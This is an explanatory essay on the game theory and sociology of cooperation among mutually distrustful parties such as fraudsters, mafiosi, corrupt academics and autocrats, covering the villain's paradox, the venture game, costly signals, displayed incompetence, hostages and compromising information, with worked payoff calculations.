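# How mutually distrustful parties sustain cooperation: signals, hostages and reputation

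## Why finding a willing partner and trusting that partner pull against each other

Game theorists, economists and sociologists study cooperation between mutually distrustful parties. These are people, firms or states that gain from acting together, but would each gain more by cheating the other and have no court to enforce the bargain. Criminals are the standard example because a thief cannot sue an accomplice for a share of the loot. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, place politicians who give support now for a reward later in the same position, along with adulterers who fear blackmail. Such parties can rely on signals that an untrustworthy person would not find worth sending, visible dependence on the partner, hostages, shared evidence of wrongdoing, repeated dealing and reputation.

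*Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) introduces the difficulty with a bank cashier who wants to swindle her employer but can't do it alone. She needs access to customer details, someone to help create and approve the false payments, and a way past the security protocols. Banks also apply the "four eyes principle", under which two employees must approve each transaction. Fraud then requires an accomplice, and the bank relies on accomplices being hard to find and hard to trust. Many fraudsters find accomplices anyway. The paper cites a 2020 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which collaborators carried out 51.4% of the internal frauds, and a KPMG analysis of 750 fraudsters, 62% of whom had colluded with others.

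The cashier faces the *selection problem*, the difficulty of finding an accomplice who is willing to join and will not report her. If she asks an honest colleague, she wastes her effort at best, and at worst the colleague goes to the authorities. She might also accept someone who is only pretending to be a crook. Paolo Campana's *A matter of mistrust*, an article for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, recounts how the FBI agent Joseph Pistone spent six years inside the Bonanno mafia family under the name Donnie Brasco.

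Suppose she does find a willing colleague. At some point one of them will control the money and could keep all of it. This is the *backstabbing problem*, the difficulty of trusting a partner who gains by betraying you once the venture is under way. Either partner could also inform on the other. In *Why is Italy Disproportionally Corrupt?*, Gambetta (2018) starts from the assumption that corrupt exchanges thrive when the parties trust each other both to meet their obligations and not to snitch.

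The cashier needs a partner who is both willing to steal and reliable, but people who are willing to steal are probably less reliable. If the two traits were unrelated, she could look for thieves first and then pick a reliable one. A colleague who has padded his expenses for years may well agree to join her, but he is a poor choice to guard the money. A scrupulous colleague would divide it exactly but wouldn't agree to take it. The sociologist Diego Gambetta named this tension the *villain's paradox*, meaning that the people most willing to cheat with you are also the most likely to cheat you. Gambetta (2009), in *Codes of the Underworld*, was writing about criminals, both occasional and habitual. Andrighetto and colleagues looked for the same tension in milder rule-breaking, and in their experiment people who cheated more when alone were also more likely to betray a partner.

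The paradox is a claim about how two traits go together in people. It could be false of some groups, and game theory cannot settle whether it is. The paradox explains why criminals cannot simply copy what honest people do. An honest person can attract a partner by showing evidence of past good conduct. But Gambetta and Przepiorka argue that when two criminals learn of each other's past crimes, they trust each other less than before, unless something else constrains them.

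### No contract and no court

If the cashier were selling her colleague a car, a contract would set out what each owed, and a court could make a cheat pay, so cheating would rarely be worthwhile. Campana lists what criminals lack, including legally binding contracts, an effective court system, and reliable information about reputations, which spreads poorly in the underworld. Criminals can still make promises, but an untrustworthy person can make one as easily as anyone else.

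Secrecy makes the search for a partner harder too. People planning crimes cannot advertise freely for what they need, and no formal institution certifies their suppliers. Online, anonymity makes it even harder for criminals to assess a partner or enforce an agreement. Yet Lusthaus (2018), in *Honour Among (Cyber)thieves?*, reports that collaboration among cybercriminals is common despite these obstacles, contrary to what one would expect.

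### The venture game

Gambetta and Przepiorka designed the venture game to isolate the problem of trust. Two players decide, separately and at the same time, whether to trust the other or stay out. If either stays out, each keeps €4.50. If both trust, the venture goes ahead and a coin toss picks one of them to guard the loot. That player can share it, in which case both earn €6.50, or take everything, in which case the taker earns €8.50 and the partner loses €1.

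The €4.5 is each player's *outside option*, what a party can earn without the partner. For the cashier, it would be what she has if she leaves the bank's money alone.

The venture game requires trust from both players and separates the decision to trust from the decision to be trustworthy. That suits the cashier's case, where the partners may not know in advance who will end up with the cash. Two better-known games each lack one of the venture game's two features. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at once whether to cooperate or defect, so a player who defects out of greed looks the same as one who defects out of fear. In the standard trust game, only one side has to trust, because everyone knows from the start who will hold the money.

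It is also a *one-shot game*, in which the players choose, collect their earnings and have no further dealings. Gambetta and Przepiorka used this form to rule out the hope of future business as a reason for cooperating.

Game theorists predict what players will do by looking for an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The reference article *Game Theory* informally defines it as a situation in which each player's action is the best one given what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

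A coin toss gives a player who trusts an even chance of being the guard. The table shows that player's average earnings in euros, calculated from the payoffs, when the partner has also trusted. The average depends on whether each player would share or take as guard. For example, a player who would share, paired with one who would take, earns 6.5 as guard and −1 when the partner is guard, an average of 2.75.

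| | Partner would share | Partner would take |
|---|---|---|
| **You would share** | 6.5 | 2.75 |
| **You would take** | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| **You stay out** | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Suppose two players care only about their own money, each knows that the other does too, and they plan to share. Either of them can raise their own average payoff from 6.5 to 7.5 by planning to take instead, so neither will keep to the plan. Both therefore expect the other to take, which makes trusting worth 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.75. Staying out is worth 4.5, so they both stay out, and each forgoes the extra €2 they would have earned if both had shared.

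Even two completely trustworthy players can be in equilibrium when both stay out, if each expects the other to stay out. A player who comes in alone still gets 4.5, so neither gains by switching. Good character on both sides is therefore not enough for cooperation, because each player must also expect the other to come in.

### Who enters, and at what odds

Some people in real populations would share the loot. Gambetta and Przepiorka model their motive as a dislike of ending up richer than the partner, and even a mild dislike is enough. A guard who takes the loot ends up 8.5 − (−1) = €9.5 richer than the partner. If each euro of that gap bothers the guard as much as losing β euros, sharing is better when 6.5 is greater than 8.5 − 9.5β, which holds once β exceeds about 0.21. Players with a β above this threshold are cooperators, and the rest are betrayers.

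A cooperator does not know which kind of partner the draw will bring. Let p be the share of cooperators among possible partners, and assume, as Gambetta and Przepiorka do, that all the others enter and take. The cooperator then earns on average

0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × [p × 6.5 + (1 − p) × (−1)] = 2.75 + 3.75p.

This beats the outside option of 4.5 only when p is greater than 1.75 / 3.75, or about 46.7%. A betrayer facing the same partners earns

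0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 × [p × 6.5 + (1 − p) × (−1)] = 3.75 + 3.75p,

which beats 4.5 as soon as p is greater than 0.75 / 3.75, or 20%.

The two formulas differ by €1, whatever p is, because a betrayer guards the loot half the time and then makes €2 more than a cooperator would. Betrayers are therefore willing to enter when a smaller share of the possible partners are cooperators. When that share is between 20% and 46.7%, only betrayers want to enter.

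This middle range is unstable. Once the cooperators have withdrawn, the betrayers who enter meet only each other and average 3.75, less than they would have made at home, so they leave too. A population in which 40% of people would have shared fairly can end up with no ventures. When p is above 46.7%, both kinds enter, and the betrayers still do better. At p = 60%, a cooperator averages 5 and a betrayer 6.

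The cooperators' threshold of 46.7% is, if anything, too low, because the calculation counts a betrayed cooperator's loss only in money. Someone who also resents being cheated would want better odds before entering.

The villain's paradox affects the value of p. For the cashier, p is the share of fair dealers among colleagues who would join a fraud, not among all her colleagues. Suppose 70% of the staff would divide a windfall honestly, but only 30% of those prepared to steal would. She should use 30%. At that value, a cooperative thief stays out and a treacherous one comes forward, so she has reason to doubt a colleague who agrees eagerly.

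The venture game leaves out the danger of asking the wrong person. A player who picks an unwilling partner in the laboratory still collects €4.5, whereas the cashier who asks the wrong colleague may lose her job or go to prison. The game therefore models the backstabbing problem well but the selection problem only partly.

### Where each remedy enters the game

Costly signals work by changing beliefs. The payoffs stay the same, but the player learns enough about a particular partner to raise p above 46.7%. The signal has to be costly because a betrayer gains more from being believed than a cooperator does, so the listener learns nothing from a mere claim of honesty. Against a trusting cooperator, a betrayer averages 7.5, which is 3 more than by staying out, while another cooperator gains only 2. A thief also needs a different kind of signal to show willingness to break the law, and the paradox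 implies that such signals may lower p.

Displayed incompetence, a visible inability to profit without the partner, lowers the 8.5 payoff from running off with the money. If the colleague has no idea how to launder it, running off may bring him less than the 6.5 he would get by sharing, and then he will share even if he is selfish. Andrighetto and colleagues describe the display a little differently, as showing that one has no legal alternatives. That would instead lower the 4.5 payoff from staying out, which makes people more willing to enter but no more trustworthy. In a one-shot game, two selfish players whose outside option fell below 3.75 would both enter, and whichever of them won the coin toss would still rob the other.

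Hostages and compromising information both penalize taking. The temptation to take is 8.5 − 6.5 = €2, so any penalty above €2 that is certain to follow betrayal removes it. A betrayer who has given a hostage forfeits something of value. If the partner holds compromising information instead, they tell a *norm enforcer*, an outsider such as the police or a spouse, who punishes the betrayer. Whether anyone would carry out the threat is a separate and difficult question.

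Repeated dealing and reputation leave the payoffs of a single round unchanged but give it consequences for later rounds. Each later round of sharing is worth 6.5 − 4.5 = €2 more than staying out, the same as the one-time gain from taking. A guard who expects enough such rounds, with this partner or with others who will hear how he behaved, loses more by taking than he gains. Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that compromising information can work in one-off encounters and among people with no efficient way to pass on news about each other, where repeated dealing and reputation cannot.

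Signals help distinguish people who would share from those who would not. The other remedies change what the same person will do, so they offer a way around the villain's paradox: the cashier can give an ordinary thief a reason to be honest instead of looking for an honest one. Gambetta concluded this about reputation in particular, writing that with interests aligned "one can stop worrying about good character". The cashier still has to ask somebody first, though, and a penalty for betraying a partner does not deter betrayal by a colleague who never became one.

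### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A derivation like the one above shows what follows from given payoffs and motives, but not whether real people have those motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* treats it as an open question whether the theory can predict human behaviour at all. Experimenters are good at isolating causes because they can fix the payoffs, change one condition at a time and watch everyone equally. But their subjects are mostly students playing for a few euros, and Gambetta and Przepiorka say that their main aim was to show that a mechanism works in principle. Researchers who observe real groups can study behaviour with real stakes, but they lose that control. Campana and Federico Varese, for example, used police wiretaps of two mafia groups, which are evidence about criminals who came under surveillance and perhaps weaker evidence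 about those who did not. Case files can also mislead about who cheats. Men made up 72% of the perpetrators in the fraud examiners' report, but Andrighetto and colleagues note that this could reflect who holds the relevant jobs or who gets caught. The public record of treaties, court filings and company statements covers parties whom no experimenter could recruit. It is good evidence of what they promised and sometimes of what they did, but weaker evidence of why, since they wrote much of it knowing that their rivals would read it.

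## Theory: signals that identify a partner, and displayed incompetence

A cooperator who knows nothing about her particular partner enters the venture game only if more than 46.7% of possible partners would share the loot. If the cashier can learn something about her colleague, she can instead use the odds that people like him would share. She learns nothing from his word alone, so she needs evidence a betrayer would not bother to produce.

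### Spence's condition

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when such evidence is possible, using the example of job applicants. Employers cannot see which applicants are able, but they can see who has a degree, and suppose they pay graduates more. If studying is enough easier for able people that the extra pay makes a degree worthwhile for them but not for anyone else, only able people will get degrees, and employers will be right to pay graduates more. The degree sorts the applicants even if nobody learns anything useful while getting it.

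A signal separates desirable partners from undesirable ones when it costs the desirable ones less than they gain by being accepted, and the undesirable ones more than they gain. In the venture game, a cooperator gains €2 when another cooperator accepts them, and a betrayer gains €3, so a signal of loyalty must cost cooperators less than €2 and betrayers more than €3.

A signal that costs both types the same always fails. If the cashier asks for a gesture that costs €1, cooperators and betrayers both gain by making it, so she learns nothing. At €2.50, cooperators would lose 50 cents and betrayers would gain 50 cents, so only betrayers make it. At €4, nobody does. Spence's applicants all stand to gain the same pay rise, so even a small difference in cost can be enough for employers to tell them apart. But betrayers in the venture game gain €1 more than cooperators from being believed, so a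 useful signal has to cost them over €1 more.

The harm a signal does to its sender can differ in this way when it depends on what he does later. Gambetta (2006), in *La valeur de l'incompétence*, the transcript of a seminar he gave in France, gives the example of telling a partner one's telephone number. This does little harm to someone who plans to share and a good deal to someone who plans to disappear. A hostage works on the same principle. Such an act may also lead someone who planned to disappear to share instead, if he decides that sharing is now safer.

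Even a signal that works can leave cooperators worse off than no signal would. If 60% of possible partners are cooperators, a cooperator who enters when nobody signals averages €5. A signal that costs her €1.80 may keep betrayers away, but it leaves her with €6.50 − €1.80 = €4.70. If she stopped sending it, others would take her for a betrayer, and she would get only the €4.50 from staying out.

### Signals of willingness to break the rules

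Before the cashier worries about loyalty, she has to find someone willing to steal, while screening out honest colleagues and informers. Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* describes how criminals do this, and Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* (2010) highlights his account of prison as a credential. Third parties can confirm that someone has served a sentence, and many criminal organizations admit only people who have. A prison record easily satisfies Spence's condition, because an honest person would have to spend years in prison to acquire one, while a convicted thief has already served the time and only has to mention it. Criminals also look for each other in places where other people are unlikely to go.

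Some groups test newcomers by requiring them to commit a crime. In an interview excerpted by The Society Pages (2009), Gambetta gave the example of online paedophile rings that ask new members for previously unknown photographs. Someone who supplies them has shown that he committed the offence himself, so he is unlikely to be an undercover agent.

Undercover agents are a severe test of any such signal because they have different incentives from ordinary impostors. The state pays an agent's salary, can invent a criminal record for him, and may value a conviction far more than any thief values a share of the loot. The law also allows agents to commit some acts that would otherwise be crimes. With authorization, undercover police in the United States have laundered money for drug cartels, run businesses that bought stolen goods, printed counterfeit bills and committed perjury. A gang that asks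 a newcomer to launder some money therefore learns little about whether he is an agent. To exclude agents, it has to guess which acts the police would refuse to authorize and demand one of them.

### Why proof of criminality makes loyalty harder to prove

In the earlier bank example, 70% of the staff would divide a windfall fairly, but only 30% of those prepared to steal would. If a colleague proves to the cashier that he is a thief, she has solved the selection problem, but her estimate of the chance that he would share drops from 70% to 30%, below the 46.7% she needs. She therefore also needs a signal of loyalty.

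Suppose that of ten willing thieves, three would share and seven would take. If all three fair dealers send the signal, someone choosing a partner among them can rely on it only if no more than 3.4 of the seven betrayers send it too, so fair dealers must be a little over twice as likely as betrayers to send it. Now suppose a gang fears undercover agents and requires a violent crime for entry, and that only 10% of those who pass would share. A signal of loyalty would then have to be nearly eight times as common among fair dealers as among betrayers. Police infiltration could therefore make criminals less trustworthy to each other even when no agent is present, because it pushes gangs towards tests that the worst partners pass most easily.

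These percentages are invented, and the argument depends on the villain's paradox being true of the people concerned. A criminal record can also be evidence of loyalty. A thief who served a long sentence when he could have shortened it by naming his accomplices has shown that he will break the law and that he can keep quiet. But the cashier would have to know the details of the case, because she can't tell from the conviction alone whether he had any accomplices to name.

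### How incompetence changes the payoffs

Criminals do not need to threaten partners who have nothing to gain by betrayal. If they cannot identify loyal partners, they might try to frighten disloyal ones, but Gambetta argues that violence is a poor solution. The burden of retaliating falls on the person who was betrayed, and the traitor may be practised at disappearing. A trade that depends on violence also keeps out people who dislike violence, so those who remain are the most dangerous and least reliable. Campana's RCMP article adds that violence attracts attention and, above a certain level, can make an organization unworkable.

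Suppose the cashier's colleague doesn't know how to launder money. If he guards the loot and shares it, she launders it for both of them and each earns €6.50. If he runs off with it, he has to sell it at a discount to someone who can launder it, and he ends up with, say, €5.50 instead of €8.50. He then does better by sharing even if he cares only about money. The cashier can therefore rely on him without knowing anything about his character, as long as she knows that he can't launder money. This gives him a reason to let her see that he can't.

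His ignorance protects only her. If the coin toss makes her the guard, she can still take everything. If he expects this, his average from entering is only 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = €2.75, so he will stay at home. For both to enter when both are selfish, each must lack something the other has. For example, she might know how to launder money but not how to hide the missing sums from the auditors, so she too would gain little by cutting him out.

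### Which kind of incompetence helps

A partner's incompetence may also damage the venture. Suppose it lowers each share by r euros and the payoff from taking everything by t euros. Sharing then pays 6.5 − r, and the two will enter only if this is more than 4.5, so r must be less than 2. The guard shares only if 8.5 − t is less than 6.5 − r, so t must be greater than 2 + r. The more his incompetence reduces the shares, the more it must also reduce what he would get by taking everything.

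The table applies this to four possible colleagues, all selfish, on the assumption that the cashier would share.

| Colleague | Each person's share (€) | His payoff from taking everything (€) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at everything | 6.5 | 8.5 | He would take |
| Unable to launder money | 6.5 | 5.5 | He shares |
| Rather clumsy at everything | 5.5 | 6 | He would take |
| Hopeless at everything | 4 | 3 | Nobody enters |

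A useful colleague is good at the joint task but bad at whatever he would have to do to profit alone. If he is generally clumsy, he gains less from both, so he may still be tempted to profit alone. A hopeless colleague is loyal, but a venture with him is worth less than staying out.

Gambetta finds this selective incompetence in the mafia, where bosses joke about their own lack of intelligence. In his account, a mafioso protects and supervises drug dealers for a percentage but does not deal himself. If he knew how to deal, the dealers would fear him as a competitor, and he could not arbitrate their disputes as someone without a stake in the business. So he can safely seem ignorant of the trade, but he does not joke about enforcing the rules, which is the service the dealers pay for.

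Gambetta applies the same reasoning to corrupt university appointments in Italy. Professors on selection committees support each other's candidates and may wait years for the favour to be returned. A professor with a strong research record can betray this arrangement by accepting favours and not returning them, because he has a career elsewhere. An incompetent professor has, in Gambetta's words as quoted in Crooked Timber's *incompetence as a signalling device* (2009), "no strong legs to run anywhere else". Poor prospects elsewhere make a professor more loyal because he could otherwise leave after receiving a favour. In the one-shot venture game, a low outside option only makes people more willing to enter.

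The professors cooperate by trading appointments, and being bad at research does not make them bad at that. Most of the harm falls on students and taxpayers. Gambetta accepts that weak scholars end up with power partly because strong ones are too busy doing research to sit on committees. But this simpler explanation does not explain why weak scholars would advertise their weakness, and he reports that the most powerful professors almost flaunt it. His own explanation depends heavily on that observation, which comes from personal contacts.

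### The dictator and the vizier

A ruler who hires an adviser has a harder choice than the cashier, because the skill he needs may also make the adviser dangerous. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, an enemy may invite the ruler's vizier, or chief adviser, to join a plot against him. A competent vizier is better at telling strong plotters from weak ones.

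A simplified example with invented numbers shows how incompetence can keep a vizier loyal. Staying loyal is worth 5 to him. A plotter offers him 8 if the plot succeeds, and he gets nothing if it fails. Half of all plotters are strong and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest are weak and succeed 20% of the time. A competent vizier can tell them apart. He joins a strong plotter, because that is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, and refuses a weak one, because that is worth only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. A mediocre vizier can't tell them apart. For him, any plotter has a 50% chance of success on average, so joining one is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4. That is less than his position is worth, so he always stays loyal, though he would betray the ruler if he could tell which plotters were strong.

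Suppose that no plot can succeed without the vizier, and that power is worth 100 to the ruler. With a competent vizier, 40% of plotters bring the ruler down, since half of all plotters are strong and 80% of the strong ones succeed. If there is a 10% chance that a plotter appears, the ruler's expected loss from hiring a competent vizier is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4, and he should hire one if better government is worth more than that to him. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 20. Egorov and Sonin likewise conclude that weak and vulnerable rulers are especially prone to choose mediocre but loyal subordinates.

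The ruler could promise the competent vizier more than 6.4 to stay loyal, but the vizier would have to trust him to pay, since no court will enforce the promise. The ruler could also threaten to punish betrayal, but a vizier who joins a successful plot escapes because the ruler won't survive to punish him.

Egorov and Sonin add repression in a later model. Repression makes a plot less likely, but it also increases what the ruler has at stake (the 100 in the example), so the ruler puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence. This leads to bad decisions, and in the model repression and bad decisions reinforce each other.

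A mafia boss can be ignorant of drug dealing and still excellent at protection, but a vizier who understands which enemies are dangerous can use that knowledge for the ruler or against him. The ruler therefore can't get one kind of ability without the other. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, separates the two. His subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the ruler's chance of survival, and also performs another task, such as running economic policy. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are developing a model in which the subordinate can try to seize power himself.

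None of these models can show how many rulers choose advisers this way. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists who wrote the vizier paper called it a "toy model", good for illustrating events but often impractical for precise forecasts.

### When both sides prefer low quality

Some people seem to prefer weak partners even when they have no reason to fear betrayal. In *The LL game*, Gambetta and Origgi (2012) describe dealings with Italian universities, publishers and other institutions in which both sides promise high-quality work but deliver low-quality work, and neither complains. They imagine a university in Milan that offers an expatriate lecturer €900 for 15 hours of teaching but pays €600, at least six months late. She teaches 10 hours and spends the rest of the time with her family. Each knew that the other would fall short, and both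 are satisfied.

Gambetta and Origgi compare three sets of preferences that could produce this result. A higher number below means that the player values the outcome more.

| Outcome for you | Prisoner's dilemma | Lazy but greedy players | LL game |
|---|---|---|---|
| You deliver low quality and receive high | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Both deliver low quality | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Both deliver high quality | 2 | 1 | 1 |
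| You deliver high quality and receive low | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column you do better by delivering low quality, whatever the other person does, but the columns differ in the partner you want. In the prisoner's dilemma you hope for someone who delivers high quality, as do lazy but greedy players, whereas in the LL game you would rather receive low quality too.

Gambetta and Origgi explain this odd preference by embarrassment. If the university paid the lecturer promptly and in full, she would feel bad about the missing five hours, and the university would be free to complain about them. People with these preferences therefore avoid anyone who does good work and look for partners who will reliably do poor work. The most convincing partners are those who can't do any better, because a competent person who is slacking might change his mind.

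That last point resembles displayed incompetence, since in both cases inability is more convincing than a promise, but the mechanisms are different. The cashier would gladly work with a brilliant accomplice who had no way of profiting alone, because the cashier objects to talent only when a talented partner might run off. In the LL game this accomplice would be unwelcome, since her good work would make everyone else's look bad. Partners in the LL game want each other to perform the joint task poorly, whereas in the venture game poor performance only does harm. The LL game also contains no temptation that a bond or a threat would need to remove.

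The evidence for the LL game is thin. Gambetta and Origgi rely mainly on their own experience. Each had more than 100 professional dealings, and they say something went wrong in 95% of them. They treat this as a representative sample, but they kept no comparable count for other countries. They also cite secret police recordings in which a cardiology professor boasted that his committee had rejected the best candidate. Nepotism would explain the rejection just as well, and they acknowledge that much of this kind of selection comes from corruption and nepotism.

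Stronger evidence comes from an experiment they cite by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, in which students in 15 cities contributed money to a common fund. In some cities, including Muscat and Athens, students paid to punish people who had contributed more than they had, though students in others, such as Boston and Zurich, hardly ever did. So some people will pay to punish generosity. But the students had made no agreement with each other, and none of the cities was in Italy.

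### Can people fake incompetence?

After Gambetta's seminar, someone asked why ambitious people would not pretend to be incompetent. Everyone would then suspect everyone else of hidden ability, and the display would stop working. Under Spence's condition, the display works only if pretending costs a colleague who secretly knows how to launder money more than the €3 he gains when the cashier accepts him. Just saying he is hopeless with money costs him nothing. A reader of Crooked Timber made a similar point about people who say they can't do maths but can do it once they get a job behind a bar.

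A long record of incompetence is harder to fake. Gambetta replied that people specialize in competence or incompetence, and that switching becomes harder over time. A talented scholar who publishes nothing for twenty years gives up the career she could have had, while an untalented one gives up very little. If hiding her talent costs her the equivalent of 50 cents a year, the pretence has cost her €3.50 after seven years, more than the €3 she could gain from it. Gambetta added that pretence can become real. People in a corrupt system lose any standard by which to measure themselves, and someone who believes he is a good scholar pretending to be a bad one may have actually become bad.

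A long record offers less protection when an impostor has much to gain or when someone else pays him for the years he spends building it. Joseph Pistone drew an FBI salary throughout his six years undercover in the mafia.

Some people instead deliberately give up their other options. Reason's *Reading People's Faces*, a review of Gambetta's book, treats a facial tattoo as a signal that impostors would be reluctant to fake, because its bearer can expect to spend his life in prison or among people who respect prison experience. The tattoo rules out most lawful jobs, so it is good evidence that he will not leave for one, but poor evidence that he will share the loot. In the venture game, it lowers the €4.50 he could earn by staying out but leaves the €8.50 he could get by taking everything largely unchanged.

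The best evidence a partner could offer would be an inability he cannot undo. Few personal failings qualify, since a man who can't launder money may learn how or hire someone who can. The vizier's ignorance can also be undone, because a plotter could give him convincing proof of his own strength. Partners can avoid relying on incompetence by arranging the work so that neither can act alone. If the cashier and her colleague each choose half of the password to the account, each can check that the other is unable to empty it.

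Another reader of Crooked Timber objected that incompetence may tie a person to an institution without making him loyal to anyone in it, since he may still be competent enough to betray a colleague. The objection is right about one form of betrayal in particular, because a colleague who can't launder money or open the account can still go to the police, which takes no skill. To keep him quiet, the cashier needs him to have something to lose by talking.

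## Theory: hostages and compromising information

The cashier's colleague can give her a *hostage*, something he will lose if he betrays her by talking. In earlier centuries a hostage was usually a person, but money, property or a secret can also serve as one.

### The kidnapper and his prisoner

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet. Both would be better off if the kidnapper could believe him, but the prisoner has no reason to keep his word once he is free.

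Schelling's solution, which he repeated in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is for the prisoner to confess to something that would expose him to blackmail. If he has nothing to confess, he might commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. Each can then ruin the other by talking.

The prisoner escapes by making himself more vulnerable. Schelling found the same logic in a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A lawsuit is unwelcome, but few people would lend to a company they could not sue. Thieves can't give each other the right to sue, so they need to put something else at risk.

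### Why the holder should not want the hostage

A hostage protects the person who receives it, but it also gives that person a new way to cheat. Oliver Williamson, who brought hostages into the economics of trade, called this the expropriation hazard.

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied investments that are specialized and hard to reverse. These lead to threats between rivals, but also to reciprocal commitments between partners who want to protect a relationship. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives the example of an employer who pays to train a new professional. The training makes the employee more attractive to other firms, and if he leaves early, the employer loses most of what she spent. He can reassure her by agreeing to repay part of the cost if he quits, or by buying a house near the office. Both make it expensive for him to leave, but only the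 repayment agreement gives her any money if he does.

The cashier and her colleague could each deposit €10 in cash with the other. Whoever guards the loot and runs off with it then forfeits €10 but keeps the partner's €10, so the payoff is still 8.5 − 10 + 10 = €8.50 and the deposits don't reduce the incentive to run off. If each instead hands over a box of family photographs worth €10 to its owner and nothing to anybody else, a guard who runs off gets 8.5 − 10 = −€1.50, while one who shares earns €6.50 and gets the photographs back.

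If each hostage is worth h to its giver and k to its holder, a party that runs off gets 8.5 − h + k. Sharing is at least as good when h − k is 2 or more. A hostage should therefore be valuable to its giver and worth little to its holder.

### Binding, compensation and signalling

Compromising photographs given as hostages don't compensate a partner who is betrayed. Raub (2004), in *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust*, distinguishes three ways a hostage can help, and these sometimes require different kinds of hostage. The model extends his earlier work with Jeroen Weesie.

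The first is *binding*, in which the hostage reduces what its giver can gain by betrayal. In the simplest version of the model, the giver decides whether to post a hostage, his partner decides whether to trust him, and he then honours or betrays that trust. A purely selfish person will post the hostage and honour the trust if the hostage is worth more to him than his gain from betrayal, which is €2 in the venture game.

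A hostage can also provide *compensation*. Suppose each player leaves €1.50 with a mutual friend, who will pay it to the partner after a betrayal. This is too little to bind a selfish guard, who still gains 50 cents by taking everything. But the victim now ends up with 50 cents instead of losing €1. If a share p of possible partners would divide the loot fairly, a cooperator's average from entering is

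0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × [p × 6.5 + (1 − p) × 0.5] = 3.5 + 3p.

This exceeds the €4.50 from staying out if p is above 33.3%. Without the deposits, p would have to be above 46.7%. Compensation can therefore bring cautious people into a venture even when it makes nobody more honest. Raub finds that compensation matters most when the venture can easily fail through bad luck, because binding a partner doesn't protect against bad luck.

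*Signalling* requires more than a valuable hostage. Suppose that posting a bond costs nothing and that a betrayer is certain to forfeit it. A selfish colleague will post the bond whatever its value, then take the loot if the bond is worth less than €2 and share if it is worth more. A fair-minded colleague would also post it, so the cashier doesn't learn which kind of colleague she has, although with the larger bond she no longer needs to know.

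To tell a reliable partner from an unreliable one, the truster needs a hostage that is harder for the unreliable partner to post. This is Spence's condition applied to hostages. In Raub's example, buying a house near his present job weakens an employee's bargaining position if he expects an offer from a firm in another city, but not if he expects no offer. The purchase is therefore some evidence that he intends to stay.

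### How large a bond needs to be

So far we have assumed that the giver loses the hostage if he cheats, and only then. In practice, a betrayal may go unnoticed, or an honest partner may lose his hostage because the holder thinks he stole loot that the police had seized.

Let h be the bond's value to its giver, q the probability that he loses it after betraying his partner, and w the probability that he loses it after behaving honestly. A guard who shares can expect 6.5 − wh, and a guard who takes everything can expect 8.5 − qh. Sharing is at least as good when

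(q − w)h ≥ 2.

Suppose both players post the same bond and an honest player runs the risk w whether or not he guards the loot. If both will share, each expects 6.5 − wh from the venture. They will enter only if this is at least 4.5, so

wh ≤ 2.

If honest people never lose a €4 bond, it works as long as betrayers lose it at least half the time (q ≥ 0.5). If honest people lose it 10% of the time (w = 0.1), betrayers must lose it at least 60% of the time, and each honest player's expected earnings fall to €6.10. If honest people lose it half the time (w = 0.5), even certain forfeiture is only just enough to deter betrayal, and the venture is worth no more than staying at home.

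A larger bond can make up for unreliable punishment of betrayal, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. The table shows the range of bonds that satisfy both conditions.

| Chance of losing the bond after betrayal (q) | Chance after honest conduct (w) | Smallest bond that prevents taking (€) | Largest bond an honest player would risk (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2 | No limit |
| 50% | 0% | 4 | No limit |
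| 60% | 10% | 4 | 20 |
| 60% | 25% | 5.71 | 8 |
| 60% | 35% | 8 | 5.71 |

In the last row no bond works, because any bond large enough to deter a thief is too large for an honest person to risk. The smallest useful bond is 2/(q − w) and the largest acceptable one is 2/w, so a suitable size exists only if q is at least twice w. Partners who can't distinguish cheating from bad luck that well should improve their evidence before they raise the stakes.

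Schelling argued that a threat can be too large to deter only if its size makes it hard to believe, because nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds. A bond can be too large for other reasons unless w is zero. Raub likewise finds an upper limit on the hostage's value only where the giver might lose it without cheating. For example, an employee who may fall ill has good reason to refuse a contract that would make him repay the whole cost of his training.

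Posting a bond can also cost money. The employee who buys a house pays agents and removal men even if he stays for the rest of his career. If each partner in the venture game pays c in such costs, entry requires wh + c to be at most 2. The holder may also misjudge h. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells of King Stephen of England, who held John Marshal's son hostage and overestimated how much the boy was worth to his father.

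### Compromising information as a hostage

The colleague may own nothing that the cashier would accept as a bond. But suppose he has falsified his expenses for years and gives her copies of the claims. If he later runs off with the loot, she can send the copies to the bank, which will dismiss him. She only has to post a letter. The bank pays for the investigation, without knowing that it is enforcing the thieves' agreement.

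Gambetta and Przepiorka treat such *compromising information* as a separate way of securing cooperation. It is evidence of a person's own wrongdoing that a partner can use to have him punished. Partners who punish each other directly bear the burden and danger themselves, and those who hire a mafia to do it have to deal with the mafia. With compromising information, an outside norm enforcer carries out most of the punishment, and the partners decide when to call on it.

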